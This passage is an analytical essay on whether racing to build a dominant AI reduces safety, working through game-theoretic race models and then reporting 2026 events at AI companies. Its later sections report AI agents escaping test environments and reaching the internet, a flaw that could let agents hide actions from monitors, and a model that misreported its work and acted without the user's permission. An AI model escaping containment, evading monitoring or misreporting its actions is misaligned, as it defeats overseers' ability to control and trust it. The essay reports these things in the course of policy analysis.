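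In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) suggests that a rival may have an easier task than the first developer, because building a counterweight usually takes less time than achieving domination. This is plausible for nuclear deterrence, where a small arsenal can deter an opponent with a much larger one. It may be wrong for cyberattacks, because a defender has to protect every way in and an attacker needs only one.

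New technology also has to spread through an economy before it makes a country much richer or stronger. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that middle-sized powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman says that the race has no finish line and that nobody can win it. He compares the best AI models to cars that can go 500 miles an hour, which a racing driver will want, although a car that does 100 is enough for almost everyone else.

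Furman's comparison works well for accountants and shopkeepers, and it gives a reason to doubt that the best model will take over the whole market. But he makes exceptions for cybersecurity and cutting-edge research, which are the uses most likely to produce a decisive advantage. A company with a small share of customers could still be the only one whose systems can break into a foreign military network or design their own successors. Furman also observes that AI companies' valuations and spending are what one would expect from firms trying to take most of a market, as Google did with search.

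Finally, the leader has to be able to make other people do what it wants. Mateusz notes that the United States was much more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and failed in all three wars. He also mentions the few inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, who have stone-age technology and have violently rejected every attempt at contact. That example is weak, as he partly concedes, because no state has had much to gain from subduing them. A government that cared less about casualties could do things that American governments would not, but someone who wants a singleton to protect human values can't easily plan to win that way.

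CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops, in phases that run from neither country having it to both having it. This phased approach is useful because building AGI first may not settle the contest. If the second country builds AGI before the leader has overcome the obstacles to a decisive lead, the leader's advantage will be temporary.

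Governments may not know which phase they are in. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles that revealed the first Soviet atomic test, and some senior American officials still didn't believe it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that there will probably be no equivalent signal for superintelligence, and that neither side will be able to tell exactly when a rival has crossed the threshold. A leader might then miss a real chance to dominate, or attack because it wrongly thinks it has one.

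### If the prize is false, and if it is real

If nobody can gain a decisive lead, the racers are taking risks for something none of them can win. In a scenario Mateusz describes, the United States and China both make steady progress and build AI into their armed forces, but neither dares to strike first. The result resembles the Cold War, with proxy wars that could escalate into a direct one. One side might become strong enough to win a major war with terrible losses, or to get better terms in negotiations. That advantage has some value to a state, but it leaves the competition in place, so a bid for a singleton would have failed.

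The AI systems themselves would still be dangerous. As Mateusz points out, a system might be able to take over or wreck civilisation without being able to reliably secure victory for the country that built it.

If a decisive lead is possible, racing becomes more dangerous for two reasons given in *The Manhattan Trap*. Rivals have more reason to intervene, and the developer is more likely to lose control. In Bostrom's example, people have three months between the crossover and strong superintelligence to notice and correct a fault, while the system they are checking does most of the work.

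The gaps between competitors in 2026 look too small to be decisive at the present pace. But we can't tell from them how large the gaps would become after a crossover, and a government that wants to reach that point first has to commit itself before anyone has seen a crossover happen.

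## How does a bigger prize for the winner reduce safety?

Each developer in a race has to decide how careful to be. Care takes time and money, and a developer that fears coming second will be reluctant to spend them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turned this idea into a small mathematical model. Researchers have since built several models that extend or dispute it.

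### The precipice model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses its safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner switches a system on.

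Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Some people might prefer a disaster to a rival's success, which would put their enmity above 1, but the paper excludes this case.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others.

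### Two teams that can see each other

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If *D* is 0.2, the laggard would draw level if its safety were 0.2 below the leader's.

When the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard has two options. If it lets the leader win, the leader's system works with probability *s*, and the laggard values that success at 1 − *e*. Losing is therefore worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to the laggard. If it overtakes instead, it has to set its own safety just below *s* − *D*, and winning is worth almost *s* − *D*. So it overtakes if

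*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, the highest at which the laggard has no reason to overtake. If *D* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can choose complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the lead stays the same, the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent at an enmity of 0.5 and to zero at an enmity of 0.2.

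The laggard never wins in this equilibrium, but its readiness to skimp on safety limits how safe the leader can be. At an enmity of 0.5, the outcome is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the laggard. Both would do better if the laggard dropped out, because the leader could then be completely safe, and the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard.

The model gives every team the same enmity, but only the laggard's matters in this formula. The leader's drops out because a leader that can win more safely than its rival will always prefer to do so. Even a leader with excellent intentions is therefore limited by how much its rival fears losing to it. Suppose the leader announces a bid for a singleton, and this raises the laggard's enmity from 0.5 to 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The extra effort behind the bid might also lengthen the lead,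 but the lead would have to double to bring safety back to 0.4.

### Why a rival's singleton means high enmity

The enmity number depends on what is at stake as well as on how much the rivals hate each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of a new fighter jet. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks to build one first, because coming second is only slightly worse than winning.

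A bigger prize raises enmity even if the rivals' feelings about each other don't change. Suppose a state values a disaster at 0, a safe loss at 8 and a win at 10. Losing gives it 80 per cent of the value of winning, so its enmity is 0.2. If nothing changes except the value of winning, enmity rises to 0.5 when a win is worth 16 and to 0.8 when it is worth 40. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is zero when enmity is 0.2, 60 per cent when it is 0.5 and 75 per cent when it is 0.8.

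Enmity also rises if losing gets worse. A state that expects its rival to build a singleton and rule harshly might value a safe loss at 1 instead of 8. Even with the original prize of 10, its enmity would then be 0.9. Expecting a rival's singleton therefore usually means setting *e* near 1. A singleton could be kind to the losers, but this would lower *e* only if the competitors expected it before the race ended.

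Enmity also falls as disaster gets worse, because it measures the gap between winning and losing safely as a share of the gap between winning and disaster. If the prize is 40 and a safe loss is worth 8, but the state values disaster at −100 instead of 0 because it means human extinction, enmity falls from 0.8 to about 0.23 and the chance of disaster from 75 per cent to about 12 per cent. A government can therefore believe that the winner takes everything and still be careful, if it thinks extinction would be far worse than living under its rival.

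It is uncertain whether governments would think this way, but Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Officials are in effect claiming that *e* is close to 1 if they say that defeat would end everything they value, but not if they merely dislike their rival.

### Information and the number of teams

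Armstrong and colleagues also examine what happens when teams know less. They assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins much more than skimping on safety does. When *μ* is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, so skimping on safety decides who wins, and no team takes any precautions.

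If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, *x*, raises its chance of winning by *x*/*μ*. Winning is worth *e* × *s* more than losing, where *e* is the difference in value between a safe win and a safe loss. But the cut also makes the team's system more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the added danger balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each expects to win less often and so has less reason to worry about the safety of its own system.

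If teams know only their own capability, the more capable ones are more careful. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, up to the maximum. The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
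| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

It is never more dangerous for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, than to have more information. Once teams know their own capability, it is less clear whether they should also know each other's. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader could lose by being careful. When each team knows only its own, the danger comes from winners with low capability, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. Secrecy is therefore safer at high enmity if capabilities vary widely, but openness can be safer at lower enmity, as in the table's first row.

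More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely, because a larger field is more likely to include a team strong enough to be careful. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

A newer model agrees with the general rule. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when an industry splits into more firms, a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed. A bid for a singleton could therefore reduce safety by bringing in new competitors as well as by increasing enmity. A bid that persuaded competitors to give up would have the opposite effect.

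### The suicide region

In the precipice model, a team decides how safe to make its system. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks instead when a state will deploy a system that it knows to be unsafe. In ordinary investment theory, a company facing great uncertainty about an irreversible decision has good reason to wait. Tan argues that fear of coming second can remove this reason, even if a mistake would ruin everyone.

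The model has two states, and the first to deploy AGI becomes the leader. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *p* the system does what its developer intended and produces benefits worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share, *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *R*, including the one that held back. Their expected payoffs are:

- **Leader:** (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*R* − *I*
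- **Follower:** *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*R*

The same catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*), assuming that the follower's share is less than half. Tan calls this the pre-emption threshold, and it doesn't depend on *R*.

A state that asked only whether deployment was worth its risks would use a different threshold. It would deploy when the leader's payoff is positive, which requires *V* to exceed (*I* + (1 − *p*)*R*)/((1 − *S*)*p*). Tan calls this value the survival threshold. The *suicide region* lies between the two thresholds, where a state deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by following.

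For example, suppose that *p* is 60 per cent, deployment costs 1, a catastrophe costs 10 and the follower gets nothing. The pre-emption threshold is then about 1.7 and the survival threshold about 8.3. If AGI is worth 5, the leader expects to lose 2 and the follower expects to lose 4, so each state would rather lead than follow. Raising the cost of the catastrophe to 100 increases the survival threshold to about 68 but doesn't change the pre-emption threshold, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region without making either state more cautious.

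If the follower gets nothing, the region exists whenever a catastrophe causes any loss. This follows from comparing the two thresholds, neither of which depends on *V*. Tan's printed condition is more complicated and includes *V*.

In the model, a bigger prize can mean a higher total value or a larger share for the winner. The fear of getting nothing drives this race more than the total value of AGI does. If *V* rises from 5 to 10, deployment becomes profitable for the leader, so it leaves the suicide region, but the world is no safer because the two states together still expect to lose 3. If the prize stays at 5 but the follower can expect 40 per cent of it, the pre-emption threshold rises to about 8.3, and each state would rather follow than lead.

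Tan adds an incentive to deploy first for people who think they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose a state believes that its own system has a 60 per cent chance of working and its rival's has a 50 per cent chance. The catastrophe terms no longer cancel, because leading now seems to reduce the risk. If the loss from a catastrophe is set at 10, the pre-emption threshold falls to zero, so the state would deploy first even if AGI brought it no benefits. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes the state more eager to deploy first. Both states can hold this belief about each other, though at least one of them must be wrong. People who want to build a singleton for everyone's good are especially likely to believe they are the more careful side.

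### What the cancellation proves

The cancellation depends on a strong assumption. Tan compares leading with following, and in both cases somebody deploys now, so the two states cannot choose to wait together. If they could, and another year of research raised *p* from 60 to 80 per cent, the leader in the first example would expect to gain 1 instead of losing 2, and the follower would expect to lose 2 instead of 4. Tan also leaves calculating the value of the option to wait to later work, so the claim that this value disappears comes from the assumptions rather than from a calculation.

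The model proves only that if a state is certain its rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, making the possible catastrophe worse gives the state no reason to hold back. This applies to the last moments of a race between rivals with no agreement. Tan says that the model concerns a race already under way, and it doesn't prove that states will start one.

Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear war. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike usually avoids the disaster, so the more destructive the war would be, the stronger the reason to hold back. In Tan's AGI race, holding back doesn't protect anyone.

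In the precipice model, by contrast, a worse disaster encourages caution. A laggard can overtake only by making the winning system less safe, so its choice affects the chance of disaster. The two models give different results because they differ on whether one party's restraint makes everyone safer. A state that is almost certain its rival will deploy the same system next week is closer to Tan's case, while one whose rival would need another two years to catch up is closer to the precipice model.

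The size of the disaster also matters in models that let competitors slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms could race for ever if the risk was low, but not if it was high. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let two states either pause or race, with an assumed 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if they race. Both states prefer to pause once the catastrophe is bad enough compared with losing. For some less extreme values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. It is a separate question whether states that would benefit from mutual restraint could trust each other enough to achieve it.

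### Adding luck

In the precipice model, two equally capable teams abandon all precautions, even if their enmity is only 0.01. This is because the highest score always wins, so the smallest cut in safety can decide the race. In real research, however, luck sometimes lets a slightly weaker team finish first.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a number, *m*, which they call decisiveness. When *m* is 5, a team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 73 per cent of the time, rising to 98 per cent when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety approaches *D*/*e*, as in the precipice model.

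The payoffs lead two equally capable teams that know they are equal to choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to the maximum of 1. With an enmity *e* of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent when *m* is 10, 50 per cent when *m* is 4 and zero when *m* is 2. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to 60 per cent when *m* is 10 and to zero when *m* is 4. So luck can keep teams from abandoning all precautions, but higher enmity still increases any danger that remains.

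Luck also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. In a worked example with an enmity of 0.9, openness is more dangerous when *m* is above about 6 and safer below that. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that openness leads teams to cut safety if they discover they are close together, but to compete less if they discover they are far apart. In a very decisive race (high *m*), the danger from close teams matters more, because a small cut in safety can change the winner. In a less decisive race, a close rival is less of a threat, and the main benefit of openness is that it discourages weak teams from gambling. It remains at least as safe for teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, as to know only their own.

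The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and American officials believed they were far behind, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4. The example is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race. It is weaker evidence about safety, because we can't tell from the number of missiles a country builds how many precautions it took with each one.

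Another of their changes makes the original result worse. They let the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster too, because a losing team may have run dangerous tests during the race. Each team's precautions then account for only part of everyone's safety, so a team benefits less from its own. Where enmity is high, both teams take fewer precautions.

Developers that want to build a singleton have reasons to hide their progress, but these results don't support a general rule for or against secrecy. If rivals can see that one developer has a very large lead, they might decide that they cannot win, but if they can see that the lead is small, everyone might rush out of fear, especially if progress is predictable. If the lead is hidden, rivals have to guess, which can be dangerous when a weak one guesses that its only hope is a gamble.

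### Laggards who gamble

A larger lead is safer in the precipice model, but not always if developers learn to use a technology safely as they go along. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models two states that learn over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can no longer cause a disaster.

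A laggard at the lowest level has only one version to deploy, which it doesn't understand well. If it catches up to the middle level, it can deploy something just as powerful with much less risk. In one numerical example, the chance of disaster from each attempt is 11 per cent before it catches up and 1 per cent afterwards. A desperate laggard may therefore gamble while it is behind and become more careful once it catches up.

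According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard uses the risky technology while it is still behind only if enmity is high and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of winning. A laggard with no hope of winning might as well give up, so a very large lead can still be safe. The danger comes from a rival that is behind but close enough to win by cutting corners on safety. The leader may then deploy early as well, partly to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

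The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support to the idea that losing ground makes people reckless. Participants played a game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round, so they could not know which round would be their last. The paper also notes that in earlier contest experiments, people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all.

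Games like this may leave out the most important part of the problem, which is that an accident could endanger everyone. In the race game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the winner receives a prize of 100 but may then lose everything in an accident, while the loser keeps its earnings regardless. Because a player who gambles in that game endangers only its own winnings, we can't assume that the same player would gamble with everyone's life.

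Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, if each attempt has more than a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, neither state deploys its most powerful version while one of them is behind. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both states deploy it at every stage of the race. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states become willing to deploy versions they had considered too dangerous. Large enough improvements in safety outweigh this effect. Improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states are then already taking the risk.

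The precipice model's findings that close races are the most dangerous and that information makes things worse don't always hold. The effect of enmity is much more robust. Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity never reduces the risk, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it never leads states to choose more safety. Stafford and colleagues' main results also hold with more than two racers, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

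### When safety improves the product

All these models assume that safety slows a developer down or makes its system less powerful, but sometimes it does neither. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the precipice model on LessWrong, a commenter argued that developers will want at least some kinds of safety because their systems have to work in the real world. For example, an AI agent that deletes its customers' files is both unsafe and a bad product.

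*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this objection. Firms that build products on another company's AI model bear costs when it behaves unsafely, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. The developer can recover some of its safety spending through these higher fees, and competition between its customers generally leads it to invest more in safety. This doesn't show that a race between developers would have the same effect.

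Some safety methods also have only a small *safety tax*, a common term for the capability and effort given up to make a model safe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds artificial examples to a model's training data to improve its behavior, and reports only a marginal effect on the model's general capabilities.

The precipice model can account for this if a team's score is *c* − *ks*, where *k* is the capability it gives up for each unit of safety. The original model sets *k* at 1. By the same reasoning as before, the leader chooses a safety level of *D*/(*ke*), up to the maximum of 1. With a lead (*D*) of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.25 reduces the chance of disaster from 80 to 20 per cent. If *k* falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. If safety requires no loss of capability, or improves the system, there is no trade-off and enmity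 has no effect on precautions.

But customers don't pay for every precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms fall on third parties. It also warns that a company that delays a release to do more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. A bank will pay for an AI system that doesn't leak its clients' details. It has less reason to pay for months of tests on whether the system would resist being shut down, particularly if a failure would harm everyone, not just the bank.

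Suppose that the first 0.6 of safety does not slow a team down on balance, and the rest slows it as much as in the original model. Both teams will then choose at least 0.6, regardless of their enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can add another 0.2, which brings its safety to 0.8. The chance of disaster is then 20 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the original model, and all of the remaining risk comes from precautions that neither team was willing to slow down for.

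## Have AI developers cut safety to avoid falling behind?

In models of racing, a developer takes fewer precautions if it fears losing to a rival. Several AI companies have weakened their precautions, but a company can do this for different reasons. It may want to protect its sales and funding. It may fear that a rival will become dominant, which is the motive that matters most for the objection to singleton bids. Or it may have decided, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the race, that the precaution wasn't needed.

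### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced its safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testers now had only days to assess a new model, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some researchers inside the company said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

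City AM attributes the cut to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) gives a similar reason in its headline. OpenAI gave a different account four days after the newspaper's report, when it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up, though experts would still examine some models in depth. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the shortened tests, a spokesperson referred it to the new framework.

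OpenAI's account is partly plausible. A small update to a familiar model may not need six months of tests. The company also wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that even its most advanced models could not yet cause severe harm in areas like biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. If that was true, shorter tests did little damage. But a company finds out whether a model is dangerous by testing it, so its reassurance becomes less reliable the less it tests. OpenAI may have sped up its schedule both because of competitors and because it sincerely believed long tests were unnecessary. The reports contain no sign that it feared a rival would dominate it.

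The new framework also dropped persuasion from the risks it covers. According to Fortune (2025), this made previously mandatory testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said it removed persuasion because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company did not mention competitors when explaining the change.

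### Promises that depend on rivals

Another part of the framework allows OpenAI to respond if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for those capabilities, but it must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which OpenAI says is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

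The reasoning is that one company's safeguards protect the public less once another developer sells the same dangerous capability without them, because a criminal who cannot get help from OpenAI's model will use the other developer's.

Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100. OpenAI and another careful company are both at 90 when a careless rival releases a dangerous system at 40. If the condition about overall risk is met, the clause lets OpenAI drop to 41, and the other careful company can do the same if it has the same clause. Neither can go below the careless rival, so they cannot drag each other down to zero, but the least careful developer now determines how low everyone can go. They could also fall further by mistake if each underestimates the other's safeguards.

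The clause only gives permission, so it is evidence of what OpenAI expected competition to do, but it doesn't show that the company has cut safety. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

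Anthropic thus made its willingness to pause depend on the size of its lead, just as the leader's safety depends on its lead in the precipice model. The rule itself therefore took competition into account, which fits badly with the third explanation, because whether a safeguard is adequate doesn't depend on how far behind a competitor is.

It is unclear which kind of competition Anthropic had in mind. A company that pauses alone loses customers and lets a developer it considers less careful take the lead. Both are reasons to want a lead before pausing. Anthropic's defenders can also argue that a lone pause may not prevent anything, since a rival might build the same system a few months later. That argument is strongest when the rival is close and certain to continue, but every company in a close race can use it as an excuse.

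### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, both companies slowed down anyway. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic and then Meta disclosed similar incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*. ITPro also reported that the models might have got out because of set-up mistakes at Irregular, an outside testing firm.

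In August OpenAI found it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can attack well-protected systems with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). For a model that had definitely reached the Critical level, the company's own framework went further and required a halt to all further development until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. But OpenAI described its finding as preliminary, so that rule did not yet strictly apply.

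A broader pause followed. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI named the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra as the two developments behind its concern. Astra had played no part in the breach, so OpenAI was both reacting to another system's accident and trying to prevent one with Astra.

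Anthropic showed restraint after its own accidents. It said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the news outlet ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to make Meta look careful on its own.

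OpenAI's August precautions did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network configuration to gain limited internet access, as ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

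During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults before it resumed training. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This is good evidence that a pause can improve safety, since a short search found faults that months of ordinary work had missed. It also suggests that the earlier pace had left too little time to look for them, although a company without competitors could also have been careless.

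All these pauses followed an accident, though the model concerned had not always caused it. Accidents can overcome the pressure to keep going, at least for a few weeks, but they are a poor safeguard against a system that could do irreparable harm the first time it escapes.

### A cancelled model

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned is the best example of a company acting before a model could do harm outside the company. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security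 concerns*).

The company gave up a finished product that completed difficult tasks better than its predecessor. A firm that always put speed first would not have done this, but ordinary business reasons could also explain the decision. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or uses services they have not approved. Another scandal would also have hurt business at that time, because the announcement came in the week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

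Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, may be a clearer case of acting early. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company postponed this stage by six weeks for new advanced models and said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. If that is right, Anthropic held back without an accident or a binding pledge, and it could decide differently next time.

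### What did the delays cost?

OpenAI says that its 11-day pause in September hurt its competitive position. It gave this as a reason for common safety standards, which would let a company be careful without losing ground, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). There is no clear public evidence that a rival sped up to take advantage. Even a rival's release during the pause would be weak evidence of this, because the rival would have trained the model beforehand.

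By a rough calculation, if capability doubles every four months, a rival that keeps working gains about 6 per cent on a company that stops completely for 11 days, and 27 per cent on one that stops for six weeks. If capability doubled every month, the rival would gain about 29 per cent and 160 per cent. Anthropic delayed only one stage of training, so it probably lost less ground than this. But the calculation suggests why companies might find it much harder to pause during a takeoff than they did in 2026.

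Safeguards can also slow a company down without pausing development. OpenAI's new monitoring increased the computing power the company needed during development by about 20 per cent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. At that rate, OpenAI could do about 17 per cent less work with the same chips.

A company that cancels a release loses sales but can still use the model in its own research. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. A company trying to reach superintelligence first could therefore cancel a product without falling behind. The training pauses are better evidence against an all-out race for dominance, because a company that thought a few days might decide the outcome would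 probably not have stopped training for 11 days. A company that paused might still race later, when it thought superintelligence was near.

### Since October

OpenAI soon returned to releasing models. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and that it rated the model Critical. OpenAI's framework allows it to release a model with that rating if it judges its own safeguards good enough.

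On 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The timing fits ordinary commercial rivalry, but the model may simply have been ready then. A day later, OpenAI said its new requirement for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training would slow its releases.

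Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and researchers and other employees told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Their testimony concerns market pressure and offers little evidence about fear of a dominant rival. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

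Outsiders can rarely tell who is right about whether developers have cut safety. Companies announce their pauses, which make them look responsible, while news of shortened tests has come from unnamed employees. Finding more reports of pauses than of shortened tests therefore wouldn't show that restraint is more common. Insiders may not know much either. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised", or whether the company had kept its promises.

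Independent checks have begun but are limited. On 22 October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

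In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The first assessments cover how the models behave and how well the safeguards work. They may show whether OpenAI released a model too early, but probably not whether its executives feared losing customers or losing the race to build a dominant superintelligence.

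## Would rivals hold back if each trusted the other to do so?

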